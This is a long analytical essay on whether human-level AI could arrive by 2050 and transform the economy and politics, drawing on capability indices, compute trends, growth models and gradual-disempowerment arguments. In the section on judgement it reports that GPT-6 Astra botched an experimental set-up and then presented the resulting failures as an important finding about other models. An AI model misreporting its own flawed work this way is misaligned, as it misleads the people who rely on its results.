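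Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, above the earlier trend. Epoch's trend line gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the model is at the top of the range expected from steady progress. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch changed the index's statistical method that same month (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). One model at the edge of the range is also weak evidence for a new trend.

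GPT-4 scored 126, so the index has risen 48 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, in under four years. Another 24 years at 14 points a year would add 336 points, seven times that rise. Even the older pace of 6 points a year would add 144 points, three times that rise.

The scale has no mark for human level, so it can't show whether that is enough. It measures how models do on benchmarks, and a model could get every benchmark question right and still be a poor employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that when the first GPT-6 Astra led the index, it had a record score of 170 for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

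Whether progress counts as steady also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. Similarly, a straight line on the ECI could mean that usefulness at work is growing by equal amounts, by equal percentages or in some other way.

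METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time people take to complete a task. METR finds out how long people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026) reports that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time stayed at about 196 days for the whole record but fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023.

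Extending this trend gives very early dates. Going from the 3.1 hours that Mythos reached in May, at 80% reliability, to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, that would happen in 2029 at the faster rate and in 2031 at the slower one. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would reach 80,000 hours, about the length of a career, in 2034.

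There are several reasons not to take these dates literally.

- METR has few tasks left that the newest models fail, and none that takes a person longer than 16 hours. Any horizon of weeks or years is far outside the data.
- The remaining results depend heavily on the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explains.
- *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the data. They fit the past equally well and disagree strongly about the future.
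- The choice of human baseline can matter enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for the task length at which people begin to outperform the model. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude 4.5 Opus a horizon of 36 minutes.

Better data could fix most of this, but Ord has an objection that would remain even if METR had unlimited long tasks. A time horizon is similar to an engineer's mean time between failures. If a machine's failure rate falls from 1% of operations to 0.1%, it runs ten times as long between failures. If the rate then falls to 0%, that time becomes infinite, though reliability has risen only from 99.9% to 100%. Similarly, a model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's collection,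 but it could still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, which the tasks don't test. So the horizon could pass the length of a human career in 2034 without AI having reached human level.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Genewein and colleagues trace the growth of AI to three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and together these have allowed the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for recent models. Multiplying the three factors gives the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms:

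1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

Data are a fourth input. Models have already learned from much of the text people have written, but they can also learn from their own attempts at tasks. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Growth shows no sign yet of being about to stop. In a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI examined computing power, electricity and data, and found that the obstacles to growth up to that year could probably be overcome. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Bogaart and colleagues report that the total computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

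Spending is the factor that clearly can't grow like this until 2050, because it will run into the size of the world economy. A rough calculation shows when. Companies rarely disclose the cost of a single training run, so suppose that the largest one today costs $4 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing. Suppose also that world output is $120 trillion a year and grows by 5% a year in money terms. One percent of world output is then $1.2 trillion, or 300 times the cost of the run. If the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains on world output by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 2.38 each year, and the time needed is

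log(300) ÷ log(2.38) ≈ 6.6 years

At that rate, the cost of a run would reach 1% of world output in the middle of 2033. The starting cost is a guess, but it has little effect on the date. If a run costs $1 billion today, the date would be early 2035, and if it costs $40 billion, the date would be late 2030.

The 1% share is not a fixed limit, and investors might accept a higher one if AI were earning enough. But on the same assumptions, the cost of the $4 billion run would grow to equal the entire output of the world before the end of 2038. Spending growth therefore has to slow at some point in the 2030s, and it could slow much earlier. *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, American voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on AI data centres, and Nasdaq 100 companies lost about $1.8 trillion in value as investors took in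 the results.

If spending grew only as fast as the economy, progress would slow but not stop. Effective compute would still grow about 4.7-fold a year (1.05 × 1.5 × 3). The ECI has risen in a straight line while effective compute has grown exponentially, so let's assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Growing 11-fold a year amounts to slightly more than one tenfold increase, and growing 4.7-fold amounts to about two-thirds of one. The ECI's rise would therefore slow by roughly a third, from 14 points a year to 9.

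Algorithms might improve more slowly as well, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the ECI would rise by only about 5 points a year.

| Pace of progress | ECI points gained by the end of 2050 | Compared with the gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year throughout | 336 | 7 times |
| 14 a year until mid-2033, then 9 | about 250 | 5 times |
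| 14 a year until mid-2033, then 5 | about 180 | nearly 4 times |
| 6 a year until mid-2033, then 2 | about 75 | 1.6 times |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic. It applies the same proportional slowdown as the row above to the pace from before reasoning models. It is also the row least affected by AI's own contribution to research, which may already account for part of the recent pace. These figures show that a slowdown in the 2030s would leave room for a lot of further progress. They are not forecasts, especially since the relation between computing power and ECI points changed when reasoning models arrived and could change again.

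Human-level AI has to be affordable as well as capable, and costs should keep falling too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen even faster. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. A system that reached human level in 2040 at a prohibitive cost would therefore probably be affordable well before 2050.

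### What still separates AI from human-level work?

If all work were like benchmark questions, the table would nearly settle whether steady progress is enough to reach human-level AI by 2050. The remaining doubt is about abilities that these trends reflect poorly or not at all.

**Physical work** is the clearest case. METR's tasks all take place on a computer, and Genewein and colleagues exclude progress in general robotics from their forecasts. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon gives us much reason to expect a robot plumber by any particular date. This matters much less for human-level AI than for the AI Impacts survey's HLMI, though some jobs mix cognitive and physical work, such as a surgeon's, which includes both diagnosing patients and the mostly physical work of operating on them.

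**Learning on the job** is part of cognitive work, but there is little evidence about how well AI does it. A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected and after six months knows how the organisation does things. Ord lists this kind of continual learning, along with the ability to learn from few examples, among the skills that METR's tasks don't test. Some researchers consider such skills central. Ord cites François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently. If so, a high score on familiar tasks may be only weak evidence of intelligence.

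Epoch's test included a small example of the problem. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new chart. The model's chart was so crammed with information that it was hard to read, while a staff designer's was clean and simple. More generally, models did worse on tasks that required them to pick up a pattern from examples. But this was one organisation's test, and each trial was a single task, so it can't show how a model would do after six months of feedback.

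**Judgement where nobody can check the answer** is the gap with the most evidence. In mathematics, a computer can check a model's proofs, so the model can practise millions of times. No such check exists for whether a research question is worth asking. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on checkable tasks, and Ord thinks that performance may level off on tasks that can't be checked. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

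GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind in a pilot experiment for Epoch. It capped the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up first. In the November round, Hong found that models tended to stick with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

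Anthropic's staff still supply much of this judgement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Hiring managers were putting more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. This is what one would expect if AI had become very good at producing work but was still unreliable at judging its quality.

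But the gap in judgement seems to be narrowing. The leading average in Epoch's test rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Two rounds a few weeks apart don't establish a trend, and small changes in the tasks or the grading could account for some of the rise. Still, if there were a hard limit on judgement, the scores would more likely have barely moved. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job with earlier models. They failed every task, but he still expected AI to be able to do those tasks by the end of the decade.

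### Is 24 years long enough?

Steady progress would probably reach human-level AI by 2050, though the steepest trend lines are not the reason to think so. It could fall short if too much progress is still needed, or if AI keeps improving at the wrong things.

The first seems unlikely. In less than four years, models have gone from GPT-4 to solving famous open problems, and even the pessimistic row of the table allows for more than that much further progress. Fable 5.2 can already do many parts of a competent office worker's job, so it would be odd if the remaining distance were much larger than the distance it has already come.

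The second is a more serious worry, because no amount of skill at checkable tasks guarantees good judgement or the ability to learn on the job. But steady progress has always included new methods as well as more chips. Human researchers developed the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 and more than doubled the ECI's rate of growth. If people keep finding a method of that importance every five or ten years, they will have several more chances before 2050 to solve the problems that today's training doesn't.

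The timing of those discoveries matters, however. If spending levels off at 1% of world output in mid-2033, about half of the tenfold increases in training compute between now and 2050 will have happened by then. If models still cannot learn a job or judge their own work by that time, researchers would have to close the gap with much less help from rising budgets, and human-level AI by 2050 would look considerably less likely than it does today.

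## Could AI that only matches people transform the economy?

Human-level AI would let companies produce skilled workers on demand instead of waiting for people to grow up and train. Once an AI system can do an engineer's job, even if it is no smarter than a good human engineer, its owner can copy the software in minutes and run as many copies as the available chips allow. Each copy can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, and a company can buy more copies the way it buys more lorries.

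### When machines do all the work

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs behind it. A common version is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. It is about one third, since workers receive around two thirds of GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

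In this economy, capital has diminishing returns. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), because a second digger is not much use without a second driver. So saving and investing more can't, on its own, make the economy grow faster forever.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Owners put a fraction m of their capital into machine workers and the rest into ordinary equipment, and each unit of machine-worker capital does the work of b people. Total labour is then L + bmK. As the machines multiply, the human part becomes negligible and output is

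Y = A [(1−m)K]^α [bmK]^(1−α) = BK

where B collects all the constants. The exponents on K now add up to one, so doubling the capital doubles the output. Every new digger comes with its own driver.

If the economy invests a share s of its output each year and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear and tear, capital grows by sBK − δK. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate

g = sB − δ

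Jones and Tonetti's figures for the American economy give a worked example. They assume that capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output, that investment takes 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If machine workers left the ratio of capital to output unchanged, B would be 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4, and growth would be

0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3% a year. This is the growth rate that Jones and Tonetti assume for today's economy, with its human workers. Replacing every worker would therefore not, by itself, make the economy grow any faster.

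The difference appears when people invest more. If they invested half of all output, growth would rise to 15% a year and stay there, and output would double every five years. In today's economy, the same increase would eventually make output about 58% higher than it would otherwise be, but growth would then fall back to 3%.

Owners would have a strong reason to invest more. In this example, $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year. Today, owners keep about $13 of that and lose $5 to wear and tear, a return of 8%. With no workers to pay, they would keep all $40 and still lose $5 to wear and tear, a return of 35%. Machine workers would probably also become cheaper over time, so a dollar of capital would produce more.

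| Share of output invested | Each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year | Each dollar of capital produces $0.80 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% growth; output doubles in 23 years | 11% growth; output doubles in 7 years |
| 50% | 15% growth; output doubles in 5 years | 35% growth; output doubles in a little over 2 years |

The model leaves out some important limits. "Everything workers do" includes laying bricks and repairing power lines, so the economy would need capable robots as well as human-level AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that land and natural resources also matter, and AI will not create more of them. As good sites and cheap minerals ran out, each dollar of capital would produce less and growth would slow. But the economy could become many times larger before growth slowed.

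### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson expects growth much faster than a doubling every five years, partly because of a historical pattern. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but people lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to output. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, or "growth modes", fit the estimates well.

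| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC | Not applicable |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About AD 2020 | About 140 times |

World output has been doubling about every 15 years. Hanson argues that this is slower than the full speed of the industrial mode because the gradual change from farming to industry is still under way.

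If another growth mode follows and the speed-up is again between 140 and 250 times, output will double every one to two weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted a little more loosely that within a century or so the economy will change, over five years or less, to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster.

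The forecast is much less precise under a different statistical model. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%) but puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The version Hanson prefers is also unreliable on timing. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have started in 1976 or 1996.

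The data are also very sparse, with only two population estimates covering almost the whole period before 10,000 BC. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth warned that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal argument. We can therefore learn little from history about when growth might speed up again, or by how much, but it does show that a growth rate can change enormously even after lasting for thousands of years.

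### An economy of copied minds

In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely" to start a new growth mode. Econlib (2008) quotes the essay's forecast that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster and the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing the observed 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead. The shorter range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's table.

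The machines Hanson has studied most are *emulations*, or ems. To make one, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The em would have the skills and memories of the person scanned and be about as intelligent. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a society in which companies make huge numbers of copies of the most productive people. A company could train one em as a lawyer and then copy it a million times, so it would pay for law school only once. Competition among the copies would push wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on. Better hardware could make an em think faster than a person, but a person with more time could have had the same ideas. Hanson expects this economy to double in size about once a month.

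By the growth formula, an economy that invests half its output can double every month only if its capital produces about 17 times its own value each year, compared with 0.4 times today. Chip factories, power stations and mines would together have to produce a complete second set of themselves every month, using only half of the economy's output. Power stations now take years to build. A large supply of human-level AI workers, each copied in minutes, could shorten that time, perhaps by a lot, but it is hard to see how extra workers alone would shorten it to weeks.

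Hanson's conclusion would hold even with a less extreme number. An economy that doubled every five years would be 16 times as large after twenty years, which would surely count as a transformation.

This growth doesn't require machines to become more intelligent. In the formula Y = BK, output grows as machine workers are added, even though each new one is only as clever as the first. A billion competent machine researchers would also make more discoveries than a million, so technology might advance faster even if no individual researcher improved. Economic growth and growth in intelligence can still affect each other. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, a richer economy pays for more computing power and data, which produce better AI. Hanson's em economy is probably the most detailed description of how an economy can grow very fast without an intelligence explosion.

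### What if machines can do only 90% of the work?

The case for fast growth assumes that machines can replace people completely. Many economists doubt this, and argue that the tasks machines can't do, which they call *weak links*, will hold back all the others. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal failed in cold weather in 1986, and the shuttle broke apart regardless of how well its other parts were made.

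Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit how much automation adds to growth, but growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

A simple calculation shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose that machines can do the tasks that make up 90% of an economy's costs, and that only people can do the other 10%. Let X be the amount of automated work and N the amount of human work, and set both equal to 1 today. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the usual formula becomes

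1/Y = 0.9/X + 0.1/N

If machines do ten times as much of the automated work, output rises 5.3-fold. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises 9.2-fold. Even if the automated work becomes free and unlimited, output rises only tenfold, because 0.9/X cannot fall below zero.

For other values of σ, the limit is different. If s is the share of costs that machines take over, unlimited free work on those tasks multiplies output by

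(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work that becomes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nine tenths of everything | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the related elasticity between capital and labour. At σ = 0.3, even unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, because physical work and existing equipment would still account for the other two thirds of costs.

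However, the calculation assumes that the amount of human work on the remaining tasks stays the same, so it ignores what happens to people whose jobs disappear. If enough of them moved into those tasks to double the amount of human work, the gain would double. In the extreme case, all costs are wages and everyone is equally good at every task. Then ten times as many people would do the remaining 10%, and at σ = 0.5 output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In practice, accountants don't become electricians so easily, but some would retrain over twenty years.

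The history of computing is good evidence that weak links matter. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but that people are not 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. Jobs have also been harder to automate than individual tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do a lot besides reading scans.

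Jones and Tonetti's own historical estimates make AI look more important, though. They estimated that American productivity would have grown about 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks but had kept improving the machines they already used. The figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to judge when businesses automated each task, a step they call "heroic". Growth has come mostly from giving machines new tasks, and human-level AI would make nearly all the remaining cognitive tasks available for automation within a short time, which no earlier technology came close to doing.

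### How long do weak links last?

Weak links slow growth, so much depends on when machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, simulated growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

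The American economy grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so it is not on the faster path. But if that path began in 2030 instead of 2020, growth would be close to 10% in 2050. Two leading defenders of the weak-links argument have therefore built a model in which AI could transform the economy by 2050, although they treat it as an extreme case.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Other economists have built models in which bottlenecks don't last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes one by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates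 every task that is essential for growth. In another, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies a different weak link, the cost of having people check what AI produces. This fits the evidence that today's models are better at producing work than at judging it. But AI that still needed a person to check everything would not be human-level, because checking is cognitive work too. Once AI could check as well as people, people would still check its work mostly where the law or customers required it.

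Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. These are different kinds of weak link. Rewiring is a robotics problem, and an economy short of electricians would build fewer factories. Parents may want a human kindergarten teacher even when a machine could do the job, but that preference doesn't limit how much steel or medicine the economy can produce. People might spend most of their income on human services while manufactured goods became almost free. GDP could then grow slowly even though the economy had changed radically.

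Physical work is therefore probably the most important weak link for human-level AI. If good robots arrive soon after human-level AI, the economy comes close to the model in which machines do everything. If they take another thirty years, the small gains in the middle row of the table are a better guide, at least at first.

### How long would adoption take?

AI that can do a job has no effect on the economy until people put it to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Better models may arrive every few months, but hospitals and courts can't reorganise that quickly, and they have good reasons to be careful with systems that sometimes make serious mistakes.

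Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so a normal technology can still be important. Factories gained fairly little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around the motors, which took decades. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If human-level AI arrived in 2040 and took as long, most of its effects would come after 2050.

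One reply is that AI which matches people should be much easier to adopt than electricity was. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but a company could give an AI worker the same software, documents and instructions as a new remote employee. This argument applies quite well to human-level AI, which by definition can do nearly all cognitive work, including much of the work of reorganising a company. It does not apply to current systems, because they still have trouble learning a job from experience. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from slower rivals, except in fields where licences or other rules kept them out.

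Members of the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that professionals such as doctors had already adopted chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. In an essay they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor later that year, both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when such AI will arrive, and only partly about how fast people would adopt it.

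Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and adds that a change can still be large if it takes 30 years instead of five. How much AI changes the economy by 2050 therefore depends about as much on when human-level AI arrives as on how quickly organisations adopt it. Even fairly slow organisations would have twenty years to adjust if it arrived in 2030, but almost none would have finished adjusting by 2050 if it arrived in 2048.

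### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked several groups to forecast how AI would affect the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI experts, with about half of the AI experts working in the AI industry and half in AI policy. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it, so their answers are more careful than those in most surveys.

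The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Respondents then made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. This scenario goes beyond human-level AI because it includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

| Annual US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Economists | AI experts |
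|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Forecast if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| 80% interval if AI progress is rapid | 1.0% to 7.0% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

The interval means the typical economist saw about a 10% chance of growth above 7%, even in the rapid scenario. No group's median was near the 30% that some researchers have discussed. Still, growth of 3.5% would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast.

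The AI experts' figures are higher even though they and the economists are about equally optimistic about AI progress up to 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by then, and AI experts gave 62%. The gap between their economic forecasts also widens, from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, when both groups assume the rapid scenario. They must therefore disagree about what happens afterwards.

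Part of that disagreement is probably about economics. In their written explanations, the economists mention slow adoption most often, and compare AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But the scenario describes AI only as of 2030, while the growth forecasts are for 15 to 20 years later. An AI expert might imagine AI improving rapidly after 2030, whereas an economist might imagine the systems of 2030 slowly spreading through the economy. The survey can't show how much of the disagreement is about economics and how much comes from different assumptions about AI after 2030.

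Karger and colleagues also examined why the economists disagreed with one another. For growth in the late 2040s, differences over how AI would affect the economy in a given scenario accounted for 19% of the total variance in the forecasts, and differences over which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about whether it will arrive. Here too, some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about how good AI becomes after 2030.

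The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario seems too low. If machines could do most cognitive and physical work as cheaply as people, investors would have a strong incentive to build more of them. Slow adoption, weak links or regulation would have to hold back most of that investment for a very long time to keep growth at only 3.5% almost twenty years later. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. But the economists are right that no advanced economy has sustained growth above 10%, and the model Y = BK is too simple to justify dismissing that record. The AI experts' 5.3%, with a real chance of much more, seems a better central estimate for this scenario.

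GDP growth is also a poor measure of how much society would change. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Workers' share of national income would fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. These changes could weaken workers' political influence. Even a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution can start with modest growth. In 1750, as it was beginning, world output was doubling only about once a century.

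## How could human-level AI change politics and power without an intelligence explosion?

An observer in 2050 could judge whether human-level AI had caused a socio-political transition by looking for four changes besides economic growth. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but checkable.

| What changes | Situation in 2026 | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Between 55% and two thirds in the United States, depending on the measure | The share falls by half |
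| Government revenue | Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens | Most revenue comes from AI companies and other owners of AI |
| Military and police power | Armies and police forces need many people who are willing to obey | They can do the same work with a tenth as many people, so a small country or group can match a much larger one |
| Form of government | Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies | At least two of the eight become authoritarian and stay that way |

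The figures for the form of government come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. China and Russia are the two authoritarian states. One of these changes in one country would be a serious political event, but it would be a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if two or more of them lasted for years, affected several large economies and were caused mainly by AI.

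### When governments and employers need fewer workers

Workers can strike because their employer loses money without them. If AI could do the same jobs for less, the employer could let the strike go on.

Workers could lose this power without a pay cut. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each make up a third of the economy's costs, and call their amounts C, P and K, all equal to 1 today. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is given by

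1/Y = (1/3)(1/C + 1/P + 1/K)

If AI makes cognitive work unlimited and almost free, the term 1/C disappears. Suppose also that every office worker retrains for a physical job, so that P doubles. Output then doubles, but labour receives only a third of it, compared with two thirds before. The average wage does not change, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. If nobody retrained, labour's share would fall only to half, but physical workers would earn more than twice as much as before and former office workers would earn nothing.

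These results assume a fixed amount of equipment. More equipment would raise labour's share again, and good robots would lower it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) sketch a model in which machines take over every task, one by one. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines take over the last task. Rising wages in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence that workers were keeping their bargaining power.

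As labour's share of income fell, governments would have to get more of their revenue from the owners of AI. Political scientists study *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can use this income to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army, while citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI would give governments and companies similar incentives, with much more at stake. A government that taxes skilled workers gains revenue by spending on schools, but it would gain little if AI did the skilled work.

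This matters for democracy only if governments granted political rights partly because they needed the people who received them. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the research in *Tearing at the Seams?* and finds several reasons to think they did. Rulers needed large armies, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded the vote in return. Industrial employers needed educated workers, though von Knebel points out that schooling took decades to bring benefits and that no single factory owner gained much from it.

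Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of people's ability to threaten a government, since unarmed crowds and general strikes can also threaten one. The same review cites research that traces reforms in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden to elites' efforts to prevent unrest.

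AI could weaken all of these reasons for democracy without being smarter than people, because employers only need it to do an educated worker's job for less money. However, it would have to replace a large part of the workforce, so this route to a transition depends heavily on how quickly organisations adopt AI and how soon robots can do physical work.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence while still holding elections and owning companies. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. An official can refuse to carry out a cruel order, and a company has to offer conditions its staff will accept. Every society so far has had such limits, so they are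 easy to overlook.

The process could start in ordinary companies, where managers let AI choose suppliers and screen job applicants because it is cheaper and faster. A rival that has a person check every decision pays more and responds more slowly, so it either stops checking or loses customers. Governments face similar pressure from other countries. Officials start to use AI to draft laws, then to interpret them, and politicians ask AI which laws to pass. Voters still elect the politicians, but the politicians understand less and less of what the government does.

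This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Even sensible remedies can cause trouble. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one institution to another.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where society is going. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them or because the economy no longer produces what they need.

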